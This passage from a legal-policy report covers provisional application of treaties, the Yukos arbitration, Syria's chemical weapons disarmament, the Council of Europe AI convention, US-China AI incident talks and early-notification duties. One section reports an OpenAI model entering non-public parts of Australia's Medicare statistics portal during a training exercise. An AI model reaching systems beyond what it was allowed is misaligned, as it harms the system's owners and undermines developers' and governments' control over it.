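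Without these limits, a minister could sign a treaty and change what the country must do before its parliament had voted. The Commission insists that provisional application is not a way around domestic procedures, but the two can easily conflict, because its main attraction is that states don't have to wait for those procedures.

Provisional application usually ends when the treaty enters into force. A state can leave earlier by announcing that it will not join. The Commission decided not to set a general notice period for this, partly because there was too little practice and partly to keep the arrangement flexible. It also accepts other grounds for ending provisional application. For instance, if one state commits a serious breach, another may stop applying the treaty to that state alone and resume once that state has remedied the breach. Unless the states agreed otherwise, leaving does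 not cancel existing rights and obligations.

### Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy and sets rules for trade and transit. It entered into force in 1998 for the states that had ratified it by then. Article 13 forbids a state from expropriating a foreign investor without compensation, and Article 26 lets the investor take the state to international arbitration.

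Under Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty, each signatory agrees to apply the treaty while it waits for ratification, "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with its constitution, laws or regulations. Lawyers call this condition the limitation clause. A signatory could also opt out of provisional application by declaring, when it signed, that it could not accept it. Several signatories made this declaration, but Russia did not.

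The limitation clause has at least two plausible readings. On the first, "such provisional application" means applying the treaty as a whole, so the only question is whether a country's law allows it to apply treaties provisionally, which Russian law does. On the second, a court must compare each article with domestic law and set aside those that conflict with it. That reading would favour Russia if its law did not allow investors to arbitrate disputes over taxes and other acts of public authority.

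The words "to the extent" suit the second reading, since they suggest that a treaty can apply in part. But under that reading, nobody could tell from the text what a signatory had promised. An investor would have to check every article against Russian legislation, and Russia could rely on its own laws to escape the most demanding provisions, which international law normally forbids. However, the negotiators wrote an exception into the treaty, and a parliament could reasonably assume that a signature had not overridden laws it had yet to change.

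### The Yukos awards in the Dutch courts

Yukos was once Russia's largest private oil producer. Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities bankrupted it by demanding billions of dollars in alleged tax arrears, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. They had also arrested its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of President Putin. The company's main production unit went to auction and ended up with the state oil company Rosneft at a discount of more than 60%, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026).

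Hulley Enterprises, Yukos Universal and Veteran Petroleum, three holding companies that had owned most of Yukos, began arbitration against Russia in 2005. Russia replied that it had never ratified the Energy Charter Treaty and so had never agreed to arbitrate. In 2009 the tribunal rejected this argument. It read Article 45 as applying to the treaty as a whole and found that Russian law permitted provisional application.

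On 18 July 2014 the tribunal held that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the shareholders and ordered it to pay them just over $50 billion. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* calls this the largest sum in the history of investment treaty arbitration. The tribunal had already deducted a quarter because the tax arrangements around Yukos had contributed to the loss.

The tribunal had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. In April 2016 the Hague District Court did so. It tested each provision separately and decided that Article 26 was inconsistent with Russian law, which offered no basis for arbitrating this kind of dispute between an investor and the state. The court therefore concluded that the tribunal had lacked jurisdiction, and it did not have to decide whether Russia had treated Yukos fairly.

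The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the awards in February 2020, adopting a third interpretation of Article 45. It held that a signatory is exempt from applying a provision provisionally only if its law prohibits applying that type of provision before ratification. Russian law contained no such prohibition. The judges added that, in any case, arbitration under Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law.

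This reading preserves some meaning for the words "to the extent" and gives other governments a rule they can check. It also makes the exception very narrow, because few countries are likely to have laws of that sort. A signatory whose ordinary laws conflict with the treaty cannot use the exception. A later ruling in Russia suggests why a court might accept such a narrow exception. In December 2020, ten months after the appeal judgment, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not have committed the country to Article 26 without parliament. If each provision depended on domestic law, a state's own judges could decide years later, in the middle of a lawsuit, what it had promised when it signed.

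The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the case in November 2021 and summarised its decision in *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*. Russia won on only one ground, that the appeal judges had wrongly refused to consider its accusation that the shareholders committed fraud in the arbitration. The Supreme Court sent that issue to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and rejected Russia's other grounds. After that, Russia could no longer challenge in the Dutch courts the finding that it had agreed to arbitrate.

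The Amsterdam court dismissed the fraud claim in February 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Russia had raised the alleged fraud too late. According to OSK's *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (2025), the Supreme Court dismissed this part of the appeal without detailed reasons because it raised no question about the consistency or development of the law. The outcome therefore leaves the awards intact without vindicating the shareholders' conduct.

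Meanwhile, in August 2009, Russia had given notice that it did not intend to become a party to the Energy Charter Treaty, and its provisional application ended 60 days later. This did not affect claims over what it had done to Yukos. Article 45 also extends the treaty's protection by twenty years for investments made before a signatory leaves, so Russia's notice would have left it bound towards existing investors until 2029. By contrast, a government can end its interim obligation under Article 18 with a letter and owe nothing further.

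### What the shareholders have collected

With interest, the debt now exceeds $65 billion. By March 2026 the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, according to The Moscow Times, or roughly three cents for every thousand dollars owed. Most of the recovered money came from the sale of vodka trademarks. The Russian news site The Insider counts 18 of them, including Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya.

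An award does not transfer any money, so the shareholders must find Russian state property abroad, ask the courts of the country where it is located to recognise the awards, and show that the property is not immune. They are looking for commercial assets because states generally keep immunity for embassies and other property they use for public purposes.

In England, Russia first claimed immunity from such proceedings. A state loses that immunity if it has agreed in writing to arbitrate, and Russia again argued that it had not, because it had never ratified the treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the High Court rejected this argument in November 2023 and that Russia lost its appeal in February 2025. The English judges held that Russia was bound by the Dutch courts' decisions on this point.

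In *Hulley v Russia*, decided on 2 March 2026, Mr Justice Bright of the High Court also dismissed Russia's argument that the former owners' alleged corruption made the awards unenforceable, remarking that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest". Russia's only success was avoiding an order to pay about $50 million of the shareholders' legal costs.

Russia appealed again. In October, England's Court of Appeal ordered it to put up almost £1 million as security for costs, citing a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Simson, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, 2026). The following month, a federal court in Washington paused the American enforcement case despite the shareholders' objections (Dreid, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, 2026).

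Russia is therefore liable, but twenty years after the bankruptcy the shareholders have received almost no compensation, despite an unusually clear legal victory. The awards still have some value because they make it risky for Russia to hold commercial property in countries whose courts will enforce them. The shareholders could also recover much more if Russia one day wanted to settle.

### How Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention

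The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects its members' stockpiles and supervises their destruction. Syria did not join the convention until after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, in August 2013. The attack killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by some counts. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria's ally Russia then helped arrange a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad would give up his chemical weapons.

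| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August | Sarin attack on Ghouta |
| 12 September | Syria tells the UN that it intends to apply the convention provisionally |
| 14 September | Syria deposits its accession and promises to apply the convention at once; Russia and the United States agree a plan for destroying the weapons |
| 19 September | Syria submits a first list of its weapons and sites |
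| 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council sets deadlines; the UN Security Council adopts Resolution 2118 |
| 1 October | Deadline for inspections to begin |
| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria |
| 1 November | Deadline for destroying equipment that made chemical weapons or filled munitions |
| 15 November | The Executive Council sets the detailed timetable for destroying the stockpile |

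A state that has not signed a treaty can consent to be bound by it in a single step, called accession. By acceding, Syria had therefore already given the final consent that Russia withheld from the Energy Charter Treaty. The convention would take effect for Syria after the standard 30-day wait. Syria applied it provisionally during that time, and the first inspectors arrived about two weeks before the convention would have required Syria to admit them.

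Syria's provisional application of the convention was legally doubtful by the standard the International Law Commission later adopted. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The head of the OPCW treated Syria's declaration as a request and had it forwarded to the member states, none of which objected. The Commission cites this case as its example of a declaration by a single state, even though it requires the other states to accept such a declaration expressly.

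In *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), its decision of 27 September, the OPCW Executive Council emphasised that provisional application gave the Chemical Weapons Convention's provisions "immediate effect" for Syria. The Council's 41 members thus seem to have expressly accepted provisional application, but the convention had almost 190 parties at the time.

The UN Security Council (2013) adopted Resolution 2118 the same day, ordering Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision. Security Council decisions of this kind bind every member of the UN, so Syria's duty to admit inspectors no longer depended on whether 190 governments had properly accepted its declaration.

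The OPCW's decision also went beyond the convention's ordinary rules. Syria had to give inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" and destroy all its chemical weapons material and equipment by the middle of 2014. Inspectors also had to visit sites identified by other member states, unless the OPCW's head considered a visit unwarranted. If he reported a delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider taking the matter to the Security Council. Syria was therefore answerable to a named body on a fixed timetable, unlike any of the governments in the 1958 test moratorium.

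In Resolution 2118, the Security Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria did not comply. To do so, it would have to pass another resolution, which Russia could veto.

### The declared stockpile and the hidden one

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which seemed credible because the United States had estimated only about 1,000. Syria destroyed about 120 tonnes of isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin, on its own territory. Foreign ships took away the rest, roughly 1,200 tonnes, and the last load left on 23 June 2014, well behind schedule. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States destroyed the remainder. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that contractors had destroyed the last of the declared chemicals.

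The operation removed chemicals that could have killed a great many people, and did so during a civil war, but it covered only what Syria had declared. OPCW experts began to find discrepancies in the declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2023 the OPCW still could not regard it as accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Two years later, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still unresolved, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Some concerned possible undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

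The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Syria, but this was of limited use in finding these weapons because they had to know where to look. The government that had hidden the weapons also escorted the inspectors and controlled their visas, their security and their access to the people who had run the programme.

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the convention. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Because chlorine has many peaceful uses, Syria could possess it without declaring it as a weapon, but could not lawfully use it to attack people. The sarin is harder to explain, and the investigators concluded that a key ingredient had very probably come from Syria's original stockpile.

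A later OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, and chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, and Russia disputed the findings. Investigators attributed some other attacks to the Islamic State group.

Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons in February 2017, and Russia later vetoed an extension of the joint investigation. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France after the Douma attack. The Security Council authorized neither strike. The OPCW imposed its heaviest available penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights, in 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks.

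Provisional application had ended in October 2013, so it was not what failed here. By the time of these attacks, the convention was fully in force for Syria and a binding Security Council resolution supported it. Syria still breached the convention and did not make an honest declaration, and the promised enforcement depended on an ally of its government.

### What inspectors have found since Assad's fall

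Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The convention binds the state whoever governs it, so the new government inherited Syria's obligations. The new government gave inspectors the access and escorts they needed. The OPCW now suspects there may be about 100 sites in addition to the 26 that Assad's government declared, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

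In May 2026 inspectors visited several of these places and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta. Syrian authorities had arrested 18 people, including senior officers and former employees of the research centre behind the programme.

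The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the find was "a momentous discovery". Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The find is strong evidence that the 2013 declaration was false, because weapons matching those used in Ghouta should have been declared, but it does not prove who carried out a particular attack.

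In June Syria corrected the declaration by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions. It regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). These were the first chemical weapons destroyed under supervision in Syria since 2014.

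The search continues, and Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reports that a team found more equipment in early November that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. Mines, damaged buildings and missing records slow the work, so nobody can yet say how much Assad's government kept. The emergency arrangements of 2013 also remain in place. The OPCW still had to report on Syria every month under its original decision, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria has asked for a timetable for returning to the ordinary rules, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

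### How far an investment dispute can inform safety duties

Yukos's shareholders could establish Russia's liability under the Energy Charter Treaty without inspectors, because Russia had dismantled the company through tax demands, court proceedings and an auction, all of which left records. The main disputes were about jurisdiction, motive and value. The Syrian arrangement led to inspections but not to full disclosure. The central question there was whether the government had more chemical weapons than it admitted, and a tribunal could have done little to answer that without people on the ground.

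The legal part of the Yukos case applies reasonably well to safety treaties. A state can owe full performance, submit to arbitration and incur an enormous debt under a treaty that its parliament never approved. Nothing in the Commission's rules confines this to investment. If a safety treaty had a clause like Article 45, a signatory that skipped a required inspection could be responsible for the breach from the day provisional application began. In the Dutch litigation, the parties argued for most of a decade about five or six words in a vague exception. The negotiators could have prevented that dispute by listing the articles that applied before ratification.

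Compensation, the remedy in the Yukos case, works much less well for safety commitments. Arbitrators could put a price on Yukos because it had shares, oil fields and comparable competitors. A government that conceals nerve gas may cause no measurable loss for years and then cause deaths that no payment can reverse. Safety duties exist mainly to prevent such deaths, so they require someone who can find and stop a breach early. The Yukos tribunal issued its awards about eight years after the company's bankruptcy, and even a prompt award does not reveal hidden weapons.

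A government that has followed the Yukos case knows that its signature can cost it billions, so it may refuse provisional application or attach broad exceptions. This is a reason to apply only selected duties early, though there is little evidence of how often governments react this way. Syria accepted far more intrusive terms than most states would, but it did so under threat of bombing, and the Executive Council expressly ruled out treating its own decision as a precedent.

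The treaties also differed in whether the people harmed could bring a claim themselves. The Energy Charter Treaty gave investors that right, so the Yukos shareholders did not have to persuade a government to sue Russia for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no such right to victims of a chemical attack, so the survivors of Khan Shaykhun could not take Syria to arbitration, even though Syria had fully joined the treaty that prohibited the attack. In the invented case of Arden and Brook, the hospitals would also be unable to bring a claim unless the negotiators had given them that right.

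## AI agreements between states that do not yet bind

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Like Arden's treaty, it attracted signatures quickly but was still not in force two years later. The United States and China have promised each other much less, in press statements and in conversation. Their promises address more immediate dangers and cover how to warn each other of AI incidents and whether machines may start military operations.

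### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force three to four months after the fifth. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan have signed too. But by September 2026, only the EU had deposited the document that completes its consent, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

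The EU is not a member of the Council, so its deposit counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. It also signed on behalf of its 27 countries, so those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. The rule is still much easier to meet than the one for the nuclear test ban, because no single country can keep the convention from taking effect.

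The convention mainly covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Parties must assess the risks of the AI systems these bodies use, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. For other private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The convention does not cover national defence.

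If Arden's treaty were like this one, ratification would not necessarily oblige Lumen to test anything. Arden could declare that it would deal with private developers through other measures, perhaps guidance and a voluntary code, and argue that these served the convention's purpose.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the convention "expressive hard law". As Portfolio summarises his argument, it is hard in form because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or ethics code. For now it works mostly as a signal, since none of its institutions exist yet. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI as soon as they sign, and the text is loose enough that they need not change their laws immediately.

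Jimoh's account also helps explain why governments might stop at signature. Ratification would set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member states. The Conference could not punish anyone, but it would monitor how members carried out the convention and gradually develop shared expectations of what the convention requires. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial strength and national security may not want this, especially if their competitors do not join.

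The EU's early ratification fits this explanation. It had already passed a detailed AI Act, which lets it carry out most of the convention, so it had little to change. The delay is weaker evidence, because parliaments are often slow for ordinary reasons. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime had the same threshold of five ratifications, including three from member states, and took more than two and a half years to enter into force. It later became the main treaty in its field, so it's too early to conclude that governments signed the AI convention only for show.

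### What a signatory could do to breach it

Until a signatory ratifies the AI convention or announces that it will not, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids it from defeating the AI convention's object and purpose. Ordinary AI policies seem unlikely to do so. A government can decline to regulate private developers, cut its AI regulator's budget or buy a flawed system for its welfare office without making the convention pointless or clearly intending to undermine it.

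A law barring people from challenging any decision a public body makes with AI would come closer. It would remove a protection at the centre of the convention and worsen the situation at signature, and its wording would make the intention fairly clear. The government could still reply that parliament can repeal the law before ratifying. That reply would be less convincing if the government had signed a twenty-year contract for a policing system under which nobody could inspect the software or appeal against its results, because it could not easily undo the contract.

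A signatory could also press other governments not to ratify. The convention has one of the five ratifications it needs, so dissuading a few governments could keep it out of force for years. Such pressure would resemble the American agreements over the International Criminal Court, which Rydberg considers a breach. However, governments are normally free to argue against a treaty, so whether the pressure was a breach would depend largely on whether the signatory used threats.

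Of the signatories, the United States has the most doubtful position. The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither statement mentions the convention. General hostility of this kind is not a breach, and it does not release the United States if, as Rydberg argues, a state must give formal notice to withdraw its signature.

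If a signatory breached its interim obligation, it would have no dedicated body to answer to. The Conference of the Parties will not exist until the convention is in force, and the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the states choose.

### Two accounts of one US-China agreement

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi paid a return visit to Washington in September, after which each government published its own list of results. The White House published the American list in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*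 (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
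| Warning channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The names differ partly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to the American text, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could matter later if one side took "SI" to cover only the most advanced systems. A serious incident involving an older model would then fall within the Chinese text but perhaps not the American one.

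The governments also differ over where the talks should lead. While Kratsios was warning against global governance, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks an "important pathway" towards it and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The two texts commit each side to very little. The countries must meet again by the end of November to exchange views, and they must set up a channel, but neither text requires a government to send a warning through it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear which incidents would qualify and what one side would tell the other.

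In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His expectation is not a commitment by both sides, and China's published summary mentions neither subject.

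The two governments would therefore send warnings to each other, but it is unknown which offices would send and receive them. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

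Chinese negotiators apparently see the same problem. According to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster cited people involved in the talks who wanted to define major risks and serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. With such rules, each government would know when it had to send a warning. These were only proposals, and Washington had not published an agenda.

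Since 1998 American and Chinese officers have met under a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take it as a model for AI because it shows that the two countries can sustain regular talks on a narrow subject. Yet China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channels were least useful during periods of high tension, when a misunderstood AI incident would be most dangerous.

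It is not clear whether the promised November exchange took place. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held its first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue before the end*. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the second session. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. Their conversation might count as an exchange of views, but it is not the same as a working session between the officials in charge.

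### An unwritten promise about military AI

The Shenzhen meeting produced what sounded like a more important promise. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by AI. Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two presidents did issue a written joint declaration with President Putin, after meeting him in Shenzhen on 19 November, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

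Even Bessent's account of the promise varies. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under the first version, a drone that chooses its own target breaks the promise. Under the other two, it may be allowed if a person ordered the operation. "Involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

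These differences matter because both armed forces are trying to use AI more. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American military use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He supports the presidents' understanding but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

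An unwritten agreement can bind a state, even though it falls outside the Vienna Convention. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Norway was bound by an oral assurance about Denmark's claim to Greenland, which its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, gave a Danish diplomat in 1919. The judges knew what Ihlen had said because he wrote it down at the time.

The Shenzhen promise has much weaker support. The main evidence for its terms is a television interview in which a finance minister described what two other people had agreed. Trump told reporters only that there would be some "joint guardrails". If Xi's government denied the promise or read it more narrowly, the United States would have no agreed wording to cite. A narrower promise from November 2024 is better documented. Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear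 weapons, and the White House published this in its account of their meeting.

Checking the promise would be even harder, because satellites can count missile launchers but can't show whether an officer considered a target or merely clicked to confirm it. Each military would have to rely on the other's word, and neither president is known to have proposed a better method.

### The warning duty that followed Chernobyl

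Governments have agreed on a duty to warn much more quickly than this, and defined it more precisely. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive particles and Sweden asked where they came from. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer. It opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and entered into force on 27 October.

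The speed had several causes. The accident had just shown every government in Europe how harmful it could be for a state to stay silent about one. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and the drafters could start from non-binding guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had issued in 1985. A state could also declare, when signing or later, that it would apply the convention provisionally.

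The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another country. A party must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. The notice must give the nature, time and exact place of the accident, and the party must then supply further information that helps others limit the harm. Each party must also name an authority that can send and receive warnings at any hour. The US-China texts do not specify what would require a warning, how soon it must be sent, what it must contain, or who would send and receive it.

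The convention also covers accidents at facilities run by private companies under a state's jurisdiction. The state must give the warning even though it did not cause the accident, so nobody has to prove that the company's conduct counts as the state's own.

The convention also has gaps. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. Parties can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice, as the Soviet Union, the United States and China all did. It provides no compensation for countries harmed by an accident, and the Soviet Union paid none for Chernobyl. A party that fails to report an accident it covers therefore breaks a clear rule, but may not be taken to court or have to pay compensation.

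A nuclear notification treaty's best safeguard against a state hiding an accident may be that radiation crosses borders and monitoring stations can measure it. A government that hides a large accident will probably be caught within days. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces, but these do not necessarily reveal who sent it or why. A notification treaty for AI would therefore depend much more on the honesty of the country the agent came from.

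### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Responsibility would also depend on what that country's government knew. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds figures on the country's public health insurance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. The breach was in the news by late September, when *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) listed it among the incidents that had raised public concern about autonomous AI.

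The breach happened roughly three months before those reports. Responsibility for the delay depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it did not notice for most of that time, the company failed to supervise its own training exercise. If it noticed early and waited to tell Australia, it withheld a warning that Australian officials could have used to close the weakness and check for damage. The harm appears to have been small in either case, but it could have been much greater if the agent had reached patient records or a hospital's systems.

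The September understandings would not have helped Australia, which is not part of them. Even a worldwide version of the 1986 convention would have worked only if the American government had known about the breach. The agent belonged to a private company, so its actions were not automatically those of the United States, and the government could hardly be at fault for not passing on something it did not know and had no reason to suspect. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem because they license power stations and require operators to report accidents to them. A warning about an AI agent has to pass from the developer to its government, then to the foreign government, then to the people who run the affected system. The US-China channel covers only the step between the two governments.

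The same breach would have been more dangerous in China. Technicians at a Chinese ministry might have seen an intruder working through American servers to reach closed parts of a government database, and been unable to tell whether it was a training exercise or an intelligence operation. Bessent's channel exists to prevent that kind of misunderstanding, but the American official on it could have explained the intrusion only if OpenAI had already reported it. Otherwise, the official could truthfully have said that the United States knew nothing about it, but China might not have believed that.

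## Self-regulation before AI: recombinant DNA and the chemical industry

Decades before AI companies published safety pledges, molecular biologists and chemical companies made safety promises that no law required. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. American chemical companies began a joint safety programme in 1989, but two large studies found that its members did worse on pollution than comparable companies outside it.

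### What the Berg letter asked scientists to defer

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria) and grow the result in a laboratory. They called the product recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other species, some of which cause disease. Nobody knew whether a spliced gene could spread to those species this way.

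On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter from eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria.

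The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. That could have taken decades, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a practical deadline. The letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay or prevent some worthwhile experiments. They were giving up some of their own work, since two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the technique.

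### From Asilomar to the funding rules of 1976

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with conditions under which most of the research could go ahead. The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk. The statement described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

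The statement still deferred some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. It also deferred growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. It asked scientists to follow its interim risk ratings until national bodies had written their own codes.

An NIH advisory committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued its own, stricter guidelines. According to NIH (1976), these applied immediately to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. The agency also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures, so that published papers would include some evidence of compliance.

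Other federal agencies agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them through its grants (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They also made responsibility clearer by requiring the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, to supervise safety and report problems in writing to NIH and to a biosafety committee at the university. The Asilomar statement had also given investigators responsibilities, but it had no penalty and no regular body to receive their reports.

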